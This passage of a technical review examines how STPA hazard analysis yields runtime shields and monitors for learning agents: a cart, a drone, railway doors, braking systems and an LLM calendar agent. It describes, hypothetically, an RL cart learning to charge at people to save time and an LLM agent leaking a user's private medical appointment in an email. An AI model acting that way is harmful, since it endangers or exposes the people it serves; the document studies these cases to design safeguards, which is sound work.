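- The agent makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle, and may not recover from it.
- The agent starts to avoid the obstacle too late.
- The agent avoids the obstacle too weakly to keep a safe distance.

A shield could not check any of these as written. "Obstacle avoidance" is the analyst's name for a pattern in the agent's flight commands, and the agent never sends a command with that name. The descriptions also give no speeds or distances.

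To find out when the unsafe actions occur, the analyst disturbs the simulation deliberately. The method provides for noisy or delayed sensors, a partly blocked view, slow actuators, fog, moving obstacles and wind. The published results cover wind and a change of obstacle, both in the avoidance phase. With a single tree, the success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
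| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the agent completed 90% of its flights. Each test had only 20 flights. An agent that fails one flight in ten would still complete 20 in a row about 12% of the time, so a score of 100% gives little information about rare failures. The drop to 55% is much too large to be due to chance. The result at 18 m/s is harder to interpret, because that wind is faster than the drone's speed limit, and perhaps no controller could have done much better.

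In calm air, the drone reached its target on all 20 flights but broke the minimum separation on the way, a hazard that the success rate did not capture. Senczyszyn nevertheless concludes that the agent is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles are like those in training. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 0.25 m separation that the analysis requires or with the 95% success rate at 4.5 m/s.

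Senczyszyn attributes the failures mainly to the wrong strength of avoidance. In wind, the agent sometimes steered too weakly and sometimes too strongly. Senczyszyn acknowledges that the tests reveal correlations between conditions and failures, but that the causes inside the network remain largely unknown.

The paper proposes more training, with 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but does not report the results. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides from September 2025 by the same team (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), reports that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. It does not report whether the retrained drone kept its distance from the trees. It also describes the original calm-air flights as maintaining the minimum separation, which contradicts the later paper.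 Even if retraining worked as well as the slides suggest, a penalty would not enforce the 0.25 m minimum separation.

### Treating the developers as controllers

Another approach is to look for causes in how people built the agent. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, most often self-driving vehicles. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. All 31 treated a learned model as a single component with no internal parts to analyse.

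Qi and colleagues' own method, DeepSTPA, extends the control structure upward to the developers and downward into the network's layers. Developers become controllers, and their control actions include designing the reward and choosing the training settings. If an evaluation or a failure in use reveals a problem, the analyst can follow the loop back to the decision that caused it. Each layer of the network is also treated as a part that can go wrong. Qi and colleagues demonstrate the method on an emergency braking system in which a learned agent decides when a car should brake. One unsafe control action they identify is an incomplete reward design, such as one that omits a secondary goal.

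Adding the developers to the analysis improves it by identifying a cause of the agent's behaviour that people can inspect and change, even though the network remains unreadable. At the blind doorway, the cart keeps up its speed because its developer set too small a penalty. The analysis can state this as an unsafe control action with a clear context: "The developer sets a penalty below 10,000 points when one run in a thousand meets a person."

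The analysis of layers is less convincing. In one entry, a layer scans the input too coarsely and so extracts too little information. This could cause unsafe commands, but it is a design fault, not a command given in a particular context. In another entry, the network misjudges the value of an action, and the suggested remedies include more varied training data, a better balance between trying new actions and using known ones, and replaying past experience. These are standard techniques that a competent developer would probably consider without STPA.

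Qi and colleagues rate ordinary STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as identifying them "comprehensively", though they rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. These ratings are their own judgement, unsupported by counts. DeepSTPA's diagram includes everything in the ordinary diagram plus the additions, so it would be expected to find at least as many hazards.

### STPA-RL: a learning agent that searches for scenarios

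*STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) differs from the similarly named RL-STPA in that it uses a learning agent to analyse another system, in this case the screen doors between a railway platform and the trains.

People carry out the first three steps of STPA by hand and turn the results into a Markov decision process. A state combines one of four door positions, one of three train conditions (stopped, ready to leave or moving) and the presence or absence of an obstacle. The agent can command the doors to open or close, which makes 48 combinations of state and command. It earns a reward for each safe command. Chang and colleagues ran the trained agent for 1,000 episodes, recorded the path to each hazard and extracted 38 loss scenarios. The agent sampled its commands from the probabilities it had learned, so it sometimes chose an unsafe one. In one scenario, the doors finish opening just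 as the train becomes ready to leave, and the agent commands them to open again when it should close them.

The most frequent hazard was a failure to close the doors before departure, at 38% of the total. This figure comes from one partly random agent in a simulation, so it is not an estimate of how often doors would fail on a real railway.

More seriously, the search inherits every mistake in the analysis it starts from. The reward rule treats opening the doors as safe whenever an obstacle is present, even if the train is moving. In one published scenario, the agent opens the doors of a moving train because of an obstacle, and the simulation records no hazard until the next step, when the obstacle has gone and the agent gives the open command again. Yet the study's first safety constraint requires the doors to stay closed while the train is moving. The search could not expose this contradiction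 because it used the faulty rule to identify hazards.

The simulation also has only one value for whether an obstacle is present, so it cannot represent a sensor that misses a passenger. Automated search should be more useful for systems too large to check by hand than for this one, which has only 48 combinations.

### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

Senczyszyn also objects that shields work for known hazards but struggle with emergent behaviour that designers did not anticipate. This objection is serious because unexpected behaviour is a major reason to use a shield.

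STPA derives its rules from losses, so it does not need to predict what the agent will do. Suppose the cart learns that people step aside if it drives straight at them, and starts doing this to save time. Even if nobody foresaw this behaviour, the shield still blocks the command to accelerate when the cart is moving at 1 m/s with a gap of 3 m, because the rule depends only on the speed and the gap. Leveson and Thomas go further and claim that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development that people previously discovered only once a system was in operation.

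The reply fails when the analyst has not listed the hazard. If the cart is moving at 1 m/s and the gap is 5 m, all four of the cart's constraints allow it to accelerate. It covers 2 m in the next second, then brakes twice and stops 2 m from the person. If a frail person jumps out of the way, falls and is injured, the loss that the analysis was meant to prevent has occurred, even though the gap never fell below 1 m. The analyst listed injury as a loss but missed one of the hazards that lead to it, a cart that startles people.

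A shield also fails when its rule leaves out a variable that matters. Suppose the gap is 4 m, the cart is moving at 2 m/s, and the person is walking towards it at 1 m/s. A shield that assumes the person is standing still predicts a gap of 2 m one second later, so it lets the agent hold its speed. The gap is actually 1 m by then, and the cart reaches the person even if the agent brakes at once. The hazard was on the list, and the rule would have been correct for a person standing still.

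Such omissions are probably more dangerous with a learned agent than with a fixed program. Training rewards whatever saves time, so if charging at people from 5 m away is quick and no rule forbids it, the agent may well learn to do it. The people who write the rules have to foresee how somebody could get hurt, but not how the agent will behave.

### Can anyone know that the analysis is complete?

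Parts of STPA are complete in a strict sense, such as the four kinds of unsafe control action and Thomas's four classes of scenario, which cover every part of the control loop. Thomas suggests that the formal structure of these classes could support mathematical proofs about coverage.

This analysis takes the lists of losses, hazards, controllers and variables as given. Checking every combination of gap and speed will never reveal that the person's walking speed also matters. The analysis can cover everything in its model of the system, but no calculation within the model can show that the model includes everything relevant.

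Thomas lists 14 applications of his scenario procedure between 2016 and 2024, in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and software, and reports that every one uncovered critical scenarios that people had overlooked. He developed the method he is assessing. If his account is right, a more structured search helps, but the earlier searches were incomplete, and there is no obvious reason to think that the latest ones found everything.

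The overlap between two independent analyses of the same system can be used to estimate roughly how many hazards both missed, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches. Sulaman and colleagues found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. Both methods found 13 of these, so there were 30 different hazards in all. If each analysis had drawn at random from the same pool, the pool would contain about 21 × 22 ÷ 13, or 36 hazards, and both would have missed about six. The true number is probably higher, because both analyses are likely to miss obscure hazards. A team can use such an estimate as a sign that its list is too short, but not as proof that the list is complete.

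Tests can also uncover omissions, as the drone's flights in wind did. But Senczyszyn accepts that tests may miss rare cases and that RL-STPA cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario. Once the cart is in use, the most informative events may be near misses in which it broke no constraint, because they point to a hazard or variable that the analysis left out. A log of blocked commands would not contain these near misses, so somebody also has to collect complaints and reports from the people in the corridor.

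### Language models as assistants

Much of the work in STPA is tedious listing, which language models do quickly. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They considered 20 stakeholder groups and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model worked through all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. It then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision.

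Some of the results were useful. Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated many of the hazards without such a systematic analysis, and give the example of an app that recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. Others were not really hazards in the STPA sense. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for instance, describes a missing feature rather than a dangerous state. Fifty hazards is several times the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend at this stage, so people still have to decide which ones matter. Hong and colleagues developed countermeasures for three: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They did not develop one for recommending trails during hazardous conditions, which could kill somebody.

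They warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model, and that people without safety training may produce a superficial analysis. They did not compare the output with an expert's, so the study shows that a language model can produce a long list with little effort, but not how many important hazards the list omits.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that gives the language model less freedom. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and kind of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Other checks flag vague words, such as "adequate" and "timely", and claims that an analysis is "complete".

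Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool with five language models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone landing system. Given the same system descriptions, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. When the team repeated the runs for four of the models with different random seeds, most of the counts changed little. This consistency is not evidence that a model's list is complete, since another model can produce four times as many entries. The longer lists may also contain more repeated or trivial entries, but the counts do not measure this.

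The team also wrote 21 principles for the model to follow, such as not inventing safety standards and not skipping any kind of unsafe control action. They tested the principles with 20 requests designed to provoke such mistakes and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

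However, the slots would not have exposed the gap in the cart's analysis. One agent with three commands and four kinds of unsafe control action gives 12 slots. UCA-1, which covers accelerating at 1 m/s, fills the slot for giving the accelerate command. The software would then treat that slot as finished, although accelerating from a standstill 1.5 m from the person also leads to the hazard. A language model might add that second context without a reminder, but the software could not detect that it was missing.

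## Turning a constraint into a rule that a machine can check

A shield compares numbers, so each English constraint must become a formula over quantities that the shield can read. C-1 forbids the agent from accelerating when the speed is 1 m/s and the gap is less than 4 m. This is close to a formula, but it doesn't specify what the sensors measure or what the shield should do when a reading is missing.

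### Variables, measurements and thresholds

Let $g$ be the gap in metres and $v$ the speed in metres per second, both at the moment the agent chooses its command. If $v$ were the speed after the command, a cart accelerating from 1 m/s would have $v = 2$, and C-1 would not cover that case.

The shield has to rely on a range sensor to measure the gap. Suppose the reading can be wrong by 0.2 m in either direction. A gap just under 4 m may then read as almost 4.2 m, so the rule has to apply to every reading below 4.2 m. As a result, the shield sometimes blocks the agent at a true gap of nearly 4.4 m. The rule also has to cover a range of speeds, because a rule that tests for exactly 1 m/s would not apply when the wheel sensor reports 0.97 m/s. The engineers must then recalculate the 4 m threshold for the fastest speed in that range.

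Readings can also be missing. In a train-door example, *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists "Unknown" as a possible value of every variable, including whether a person is in the doorway. If the cart's software records a missing echo as a very large distance, it treats a dead sensor as an empty corridor and never applies C-1. Treating an unknown gap as below 4 m avoids this.

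The cart's thresholds come from physics, but for some systems they have to come from data. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, wrote rules for software that controls an insulin pump. One rule forbids the software to reduce insulin when blood glucose is above target and rising, while the insulin still active in the body is falling and below a threshold. To find the thresholds, the researchers injected faults into simulated controllers and, for each patient separately, fitted the values to runs that ended in a hazard. The resulting monitor scored up to 1.4 times as high as several alternatives on a measure that counts both missed hazards and false alarms. However, the simulated patients never ate or exercised, so the thresholds may not suit a patient who has just eaten.

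Finally, the rule needs a time horizon. The cart's rules apply as long as the cart is running, and the shield checks them once a second, before the command reaches the motor. The effects of a command last longer than a second, but the 4 m threshold allows for the distance the cart covers while stopping.

### The temporal logic operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard notation for rules about sequences of steps. It combines ordinary logic, where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ "or", $\neg$ "not" and $\rightarrow$ "if … then", with a few operators about time:

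- $G\,p$ (globally): $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $F\,p$ (finally): $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- $X\,p$ (next): $p$ holds at the next step.
- $p\,U\,q$ (until): $q$ holds now or at some later step, and $p$ holds at every step before that.

C-1 then becomes $G((v = 1 \wedge g < 4) \rightarrow \neg\text{accelerate})$, which means that at every step, if the speed is 1 m/s and the gap is below 4 m, the command is not "accelerate".

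### A rule shape for each kind of unsafe control action

The four kinds of unsafe control action lead to rules of different forms. In the table, $c$ is the context, $a$ is the action, and $F_{\le k}$ means "within $k$ steps".

| Kind | Rule shape | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | Prohibition | $G(c \rightarrow \neg a)$ |
| Not provided | Obligation | $G(c \rightarrow a)$ |
| Too late | Deadline | $G((\neg c \wedge X c) \rightarrow X F_{\le k}\, a)$ |
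| Wrong order ($b$ before $a$) | Ordering | $(\neg b\; U\; a) \vee G \neg b$ |
| Stopped too soon | Minimum duration | $G((c \wedge a) \rightarrow X(c \rightarrow a))$ |
| Applied too long | Maximum duration | $G((c \wedge a) \rightarrow X(\neg c \rightarrow \neg a))$ |

The prohibition and the two duration formulas follow *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024), which proposed a way to generate such formulas automatically. Petzold and von Hanxleden point out in *Safe Behavior Model Synthesis* that STPA has no official interpretation of the kinds of unsafe control action, so anyone who formalises them has to choose one. Generating the formulas automatically also requires the analyst to write each context as a table of variables and values, because free text is too informal.

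A "not provided" constraint can require the controller to give the command at every step while the context lasts, or only at least once in that time. Petzold and von Hanxleden prefer the second reading, because the first also covers commands that come too late or stop too soon. For the cart, the second reading is dangerous. Suppose the speed is 2 m/s and the gap is 3.5 m. The agent holds, which shrinks the gap to 1.5 m, and then brakes, which leaves 0.5 m. It has braked once while the context of C-2 applied, so it has satisfied the second reading and still caused the hazard. Even so, the formulas that Petzold and von Hanxleden print for their own example, an adaptive cruise control, use the first reading.

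These formulas are easy to get wrong. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner proposed $G((c \rightarrow a) \wedge \neg(c\,U\,a))$ for a command that comes too late, but Petzold and von Hanxleden later showed that this rejects some runs in which the controller acts on time. In fact, it rejects every run in which the context ever arises, because the first half of the formula then requires the action immediately, which makes $c\,U\,a$ true and so violates the second half.

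Their replacement requires the action at the first step of the context, and the table relaxes this to a deadline of $k$ steps. Their formula for a command that comes too early checks only the last step before the context begins, so a controller that acts two steps early and then stops would pass.

### The four rules for the cart

The cart's constraints translate as follows:

- **Rule 1 (from C-1):** $G((v = 1 \wedge g < 4) \rightarrow \neg\text{accelerate})$
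- **Rule 2 (from C-2):** $G((v = 2 \wedge g < 4) \rightarrow \text{brake})$
- **Rule 3 (from C-3):** $G\,\neg(v = 2 \wedge g < 2)$
- **Rule 4 (from C-4):** $G((\text{brake} \wedge X(v = 1 \wedge g < 2)) \rightarrow X\,\text{brake})$

C-3 requires the agent to start braking from 2 m/s before the gap falls below 2 m. A cart still moving at 2 m/s has not started to brake, so the constraint forbids a speed of 2 m/s when the gap is below 2 m.

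Rule 3 does not specify a command, so a shield has to predict which commands would break it. At 2 m/s with a gap below 4 m, holding would take the gap below 2 m, so the shield must brake, as Rule 2 requires. Accelerating from 1 m/s with a gap below 4 m would also produce the forbidden combination, and Rule 1 already prohibits that. Rule 3 with one step of prediction can therefore replace Rules 1 and 2. Some violations become unavoidable several steps before they occur, and finding those steps requires a separate calculation.

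Rule 4 differs from the template for "stopped too soon" because the template applies only if the context is already true when the agent first brakes. In the example behind UCA-4, the agent brakes at 2 m/s with a gap of exactly 2 m, and the cart is at 1 m/s with a gap below 2 m only after that. The template would let the agent hold at that point and roll the last metre.

A simpler and stronger version of Rule 4 is $G((v = 1 \wedge g < 2) \rightarrow \text{brake})$. Holding at 1 m/s with less than 2 m to go always leads to the hazard, whether or not the agent was braking before. Neither version stops the cart from setting off when the person is 1.5 m away, because the analysis omitted that case and an accurate translation does not add it.

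### Why obligations need substitution, and deadlines need memory

A shield can enforce Rule 1 by dropping commands. If the agent sends an accelerate command when the cart is moving at 1 m/s with a gap of 3 m, the shield drops the command and the cart keeps its speed. To enforce Rule 2, the shield has to send its own brake command. At 2 m/s with a gap of 3 m, a hold command breaks the rule, and dropping it would leave the cart moving at 2 m/s.

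*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares what monitors can enforce when they can only halt a program, when they can also drop single actions, when they can instead insert them, and when they can do both. In computer security, the paper's subject, halting a program often makes it harmless, but halting the cart's agent would leave the cart rolling. The paper also lists cases in which a monitor fails, for example because it can't observe an action, can't react in time, or lacks the data needed to insert an action.

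A substitute action also has to work. The insulin monitor stopped delivery when it predicted too much insulin and gave a fixed maximum dose when it predicted too little. Zhou and colleagues report that this prevented 54% of the potential hazards. They kept the response simple to compare monitors fairly, and a better choice of dose might well prevent more.

A shield can never catch an agent breaking an obligation that has no deadline. An agent that hasn't braked yet might still obey the rule "eventually brake" later. The shield could send the brake command itself, but the rule would allow it to do so after the collision. Computer scientists call such a rule a liveness property. A safety property is one whose violation can be detected at a definite step, and Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield only from the safety part of the specification. Adding a time limit lets the shield detect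 a missed obligation. Zhou and colleagues' rule for corrective doses, for example, requires the dose within a time $t_s$ of the start of the dangerous context. They leave $t_s$ open, but suggest the time between a fault and the resulting hazard as an upper bound.

To enforce a time limit, the shield must track how long ago the context began. It also needs memory to enforce a minimum duration. The valve on the hot water tank has to keep each setting for three seconds, so the shield needs both the present water level and the stored time since the last change to decide whether the valve may close. Rule 4 as written requires the shield to remember the previous command, but the stronger version requires no memory. In the Markov decision process, anything remembered becomes part of the state. The cart's state grows from $(g, v)$ to $(g, v, \text{last command})$, and every extra timer multiplies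 the number of states. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) builds shields for deadlines and durations from timed automata, which are state machines with clocks.

### Monitors at several levels of an emergency braking system

A shield that checks only commands can miss the faults that lead to bad commands. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) therefore derived rules from loss scenarios as well as unsafe control actions. They studied a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. When the braking controller brakes, it sends a status number from 1 to 3 to a separate speed controller, which should then release the throttle.

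In one loss scenario, the car brakes and accelerates at the same time. Gautham and colleagues identified three possible causes and wrote a rule to detect each one:

| Cause | Rule |
|---|---|
| The speed controller ignores the status. | If the status is 1, 2 or 3, the speed controller has released the throttle. |
| The status message arrives late. | Successive messages arrive less than $T_{\text{safe}}$ apart. |
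| The braking controller does not update the status. | If the deceleration exceeds $D_{\text{safe}}$, the status is not 0. |

Functional monitors check how each controller behaves, network monitors check the messages between controllers, and data monitors check the signals from sensors and actuators.

The team then injected faults into the simulation. In the first test, the fault affected the status signal, so the speed controller kept the throttle on while the car braked. After 4 seconds, the distance to the object ahead had fallen to 1.9 m, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m. The functional monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before the hazard. The network monitor and the monitor at the speed controller detected nothing, because the messages arrived normally and the speed controller responded correctly to the wrong status.

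In the second test, a simulated attacker inserted sporadic messages into the car's internal network, which delayed the distance and speed data. The network monitor detected this much earlier than the functional monitor at the braking controller, which detected a problem only when the time to collision was shorter than the time needed to stop and the car was not slowing down.

These results support placing monitors close to the possible causes. But both faults came from scenarios the team had already used to write the rules, so the tests give little information about unforeseen faults. The team did not report how often the monitors raised false alarms. The monitors only detected problems, and in the first test the car still came too close.

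The cart could use a similar monitor for the range sensor whose readings arrive one second late. A time stamp on each reading would reveal the delay immediately. Comparing successive readings would not reveal it while the cart moves steadily at 2 m/s, because each reading would still be 2 m lower than the last.

### Checking each refinement with Event-B

Rules written for individual parts may not achieve the original goal. Researchers at the University of Southampton address this problem by combining STPA with Event-B, a mathematical modelling language. An Event-B model has variables, invariants that must always hold, and events that change the variables. Each event has a guard, a condition that must be true before the event can happen. A guard on a command therefore works like the prohibition in a shield.

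The designer begins with a simple model and adds detail in stages, called refinements. At each stage, the software tool Rodin generates statements that the designer has to prove. One of them is that a new guard is at least as strict as the guard it replaces.

*Designing Critical Systems using Hierarchical STPA and Event-B* (Salehi Fathabadi, Snook and colleagues) applies this to a secure room that only authorised people may enter. In the first model, the invariant requires everyone in the room to be authorised, and the guard on entering checks the person's authorisation. The next model adds a door that opens only for authorised people, and a person may now enter if the door is open.

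Proving that this is equivalent requires the further assumption that everybody standing near the door when it is open is authorised. Otherwise, an unauthorised person can follow an authorised one through. The team first made this assumption an invariant, but then found in simulation that an unauthorised person waiting outside could trap an authorised person in the room, because the door would not open.

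In the revised model, the team assumed instead that the presence of authorised people deters others from slipping in. They consider this more realistic, but it makes security depend on how people behave, and the proof doesn't show that authorised people will challenge a stranger. The proof is useful because it exposed an assumption that had been overlooked in the informal analysis.

A proof also cannot show whether a formula expresses what its writer meant. In *A Rigorous Iterative Analysis Approach for Capturing the Safety Requirements*, Alotaibi, Hoang and Butler modelled a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. One requirement is that the driver must be aware before the system becomes active. The printed invariant states the converse, that if the driver is aware, the system is in one of its five operating stages. A car that steers itself while the driver sleeps would satisfy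 this invariant, so it does not enforce the requirement, though other parts of the model may.

### A hard case: language model agents that use tools

The cart's rules concern distance and speed, which sensors can measure. Rules for an agent built on a language model may instead concern where information goes. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user's appointment for a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues.

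Doshi and colleagues start from losses such as a breach of privacy and derive two requirements. Notification emails must not contain private information unless the user has authorised it, and the agent must promptly tell the other attendees about any change. They refine these into two specifications. The first requires an email to exclude anything that must be kept private from its recipient, and treats information derived from private data as at least as private as the original. The second requires that emails to every attendee directly follow each change to an event.

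The first specification is a prohibition, but its context is hard to measure. The shield has to identify which parts of an email came from private data, even if the agent has reworded them. Information-flow control, a method from computer security, handles this by attaching labels to data and copying them to anything the program computes from that data. The shield can then check the labels instead of interpreting the text. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents, states the basic rule for confidentiality, which is that data may leave only if every recipient has permission to read it.

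Labels can easily block too much. The agent moves the meeting to 3 pm because of the private appointment, so the new time is derived from private data. The first specification, applied strictly, would forbid telling colleagues when the meeting is. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the label on an agent's whole context can quickly become too restrictive. One remedy is to keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that designers must decide which parts of the context to label separately, even though a language model processes them as a single stream.

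The difficulty also has a theoretical cause. An email depends on a secret if the agent would have written something different had the secret been different. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a rule against this kind of dependence concerns a set of possible runs, while a monitor observes only one. Labels avoid this problem by tracking everything the secret might have influenced, so they tend to overestimate what depends on it.

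The second specification obliges the agent to act, and to do so in a particular order. If a meeting has three attendees, the shield must track which of them have been emailed. It can enforce part of the rule by blocking every other tool call until all the emails have gone out. This works because calendar operations can be delayed, unlike control actions for a cart moving at 2 m/s. But if the agent stops without sending the emails, nobody learns about the change, so the shield would also need a deadline and a standard message that it could send itself. *APPA* (2026) keeps the history such rules need in a log of past events, which its preconditions for tool calls can reference.

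Doshi and colleagues demonstrated a small formal model of the calendar agent, written in a language called Alloy. A program searched every run of the model up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found runs that leaked private data. With the rules and the required user confirmations, it found none, and harmless runs such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying the participants were still possible. This result assumes that every label is correct.

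Doshi and colleagues only proposed the rest. Tools would carry labels declaring what they can do, how confidential their data is and how far to trust their output. A separate policy engine would then block a tool call, allow it, require it or ask the user. They had not yet built the engine or tested the approach with real tools. The model also doesn't show where reliable labels would come from, which is probably the harder problem in practice, especially for tools from outside vendors.

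### What the translation loses

Vague words are the easiest problem to notice in a constraint. Gautham and colleagues' controller constraint requires the car to brake when the controller "detects an imminent collision". They made "imminent" precise by comparing the time to collision with the time needed to stop. The word "detects" is a bigger problem, because a controller that fails to detect an imminent collision can keep driving without breaking the constraint. The rule should therefore depend on the actual state of the road rather than on what the controller detects.

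Even a precise-looking variable can be ambiguous. Their third rule refers to deceleration, which could mean the controller's braking signal or the car's measured deceleration. The rule works as intended with the first meaning, but with the second, a driver who brakes hard would set off an alarm.

Some variables have no sensor. In the lane-centring model, Alotaibi and colleagues define the driver's awareness by hands on the steering wheel and a further monitoring signal. A driver who holds the wheel while thinking about something else will still count as aware. The cart's sensors cannot measure whether a person is about to step forward, which matters more than almost anything they do measure. Engineers can instead assume the worst case, for example that anybody may walk towards the cart at 1.5 m/s. A machine can then check the rule, but the cart will brake for many people who were not going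 to move.

Other constraints apply to people and organisations. "The developer must not set a penalty below 10,000 points" may prevent the collision at the blind doorway, but no filter on the cart's commands can enforce it, because the developer chooses the penalty before the agent sends any commands. This constraint should be checked in a design review, or by software that blocks training if the penalty is too low.

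Such a software gate is sometimes available. When Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own hazard analysis tool, they treated the on-call engineer as one of the controllers. One hazard they found was that somebody could email a report with unresolved errors. They derived eight principles for the machinery around the language model, each tied to a specific place in the code. A gate can hold back a report until the error list is empty, but it can't detect whether the engineer resolved the errors properly or just dismissed them. Similarly, a cart can be built not to start without a signed record of this month's brake test, but a signature doesn't prove that anybody tested the brakes.

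## Working out which actions are safe

The rule "keep a gap of at least 1 m" separates acceptable states from unacceptable ones, but a shield has to decide which commands to block. A one-step check, which predicts the state one second ahead and blocks any command that leads straight to the hazard, acts too late. It would let the agent accelerate from 1 m/s at a gap of 3 m, because that leaves a gap of 1 m. As the hazard analysis showed, the cart then reaches the person even if the agent brakes at once, so every command is already unsafe when the check first finds a problem.

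*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes the same situation in flight, where an aircraft is still at the minimum permitted distance from its formation leader but is closing too fast to avoid a collision.

Looking two steps ahead would be enough for this cart. A cart with a top speed of 3 m/s would need three steps, and a train would need far more. Engineers can compute the safe set instead of guessing the number of steps. This set contains the states from which some sequence of available actions avoids the hazard indefinitely.

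### Removing the doomed states

The algorithm works by elimination:

1. Start with every state that is not itself hazardous.
2. Remove each state in which every available action leads to a hazardous state or to one already removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.

The states that remain form the safe set. Each has at least one action that keeps the agent in the set, so the agent can avoid the hazard indefinitely. The shield allows every such action and blocks all others. The procedure always ends if the number of states is finite, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a version whose running time grows linearly with the size of the model.

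If the cart's gap is measured in whole metres, the first pass removes only one state, a gap of 1 m at 2 m/s, because the gap falls to 0 even if the cart brakes. At the same speed with a gap of 2 m, one brake command slows the cart to 1 m/s and leaves a gap of 1 m, and a second stops it there. The second pass removes nothing. If the gap can take any value, the calculation removes every state with a speed of 2 m/s and a gap below 2 m.

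A command that sets a new speed moves the cart that many metres in the next second, so the command is safe only if the cart would still be in the safe set after that move.

| New speed | Distance covered | Gap that must remain | Gap needed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 m/s | 1 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 2 m | 4 m |

At a new speed of 3 m/s, the cart would need 7 m, since it would cover 3 m, 2 m and then 1 m before stopping with 1 m left.

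This table covers all four constraints from the hazard analysis. For example, accelerating from 1 m/s and holding at 2 m/s both give a new speed of 2 m/s, so both need 4 m. The table also covers the case the analysis missed, which is setting off from a standstill. This gives a new speed of 1 m/s, which needs 2 m, so the shield blocks it when the person is 1.5 m away. The algorithm finds this case because it checks every command in every state of its model, though the analyst still has to supply the model's variables.

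The algorithm can also settle some conflicts between constraints, such as the one over the loose load that falls off if the cart brakes at 2 m/s. If the algorithm treats losing the load as hazardous too, a cart with a loose load cannot safely slow down from 2 m/s, so it will eventually reach a hazard however far away the person is. The first pass removes states at that speed with gaps below 3 m, the next removes those with gaps below 5 m, and so on until only states at 0 and 1 m/s remain. The shield therefore never lets a cart with a loose load reach 2 m/s. The algorithm has arrived at one of the two remedies open to the engineers, which was to lower the top speed.

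### A game against the environment

So far, the next state has depended only on the command, but it usually also depends on things the agent does not control, such as wind or other people. Alshiekh and colleagues handle this by treating shield synthesis, the automatic construction of a shield from rules and a model, as a game between the system and its environment. The environment can do anything the model allows, and the system chooses the actions. The system loses if the game reaches an unsafe state. The states from which it can always avoid losing form the winning region, which is the safe set under the worst possible behaviour of the environment.

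The elimination algorithm must be changed to remove a state if, for every action the agent can choose, some response from the environment leads to a hazardous or removed state. In the drone example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone next to a building can fly north or east, but the wind may push it diagonally into the building on either move. The algorithm therefore removes that cell, even though a crash is not certain. Further passes remove cells from which the wind could force a crash in two or three steps. The algorithm does not use probabilities, so it treats rare and common gusts the same way.

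In the hot water tank example, the method produced thresholds that nobody had written into the rules. Alshiekh and colleagues specified that the open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and that users draw off 0 to 1. Combining this model with the rules gave a game with 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve, once opened, must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nobody uses any. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Both thresholds follow from the tank's capacity, the flow rates and the three-second limit.

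Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the rules and interferes as little as possible, given the model of the environment. It blocks an action only if some behaviour allowed by the model could then make a violation unavoidable. The model has to include everything the real environment can do, and engineers usually simplify it by including some things the environment can't do. The shield then stays safe but blocks more actions than it needs to.

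### When no action is safe

Now suppose the person may walk towards the cart at 1 m/s. Even if the cart stands still, the gap can shrink by 1 m every second. The first pass of the algorithm removes every state with a gap below 2 m, the next removes those below 3 m, and so on until no states are left. A cart that only drives forwards therefore cannot guarantee a gap of 1 m, whatever distance it starts from.

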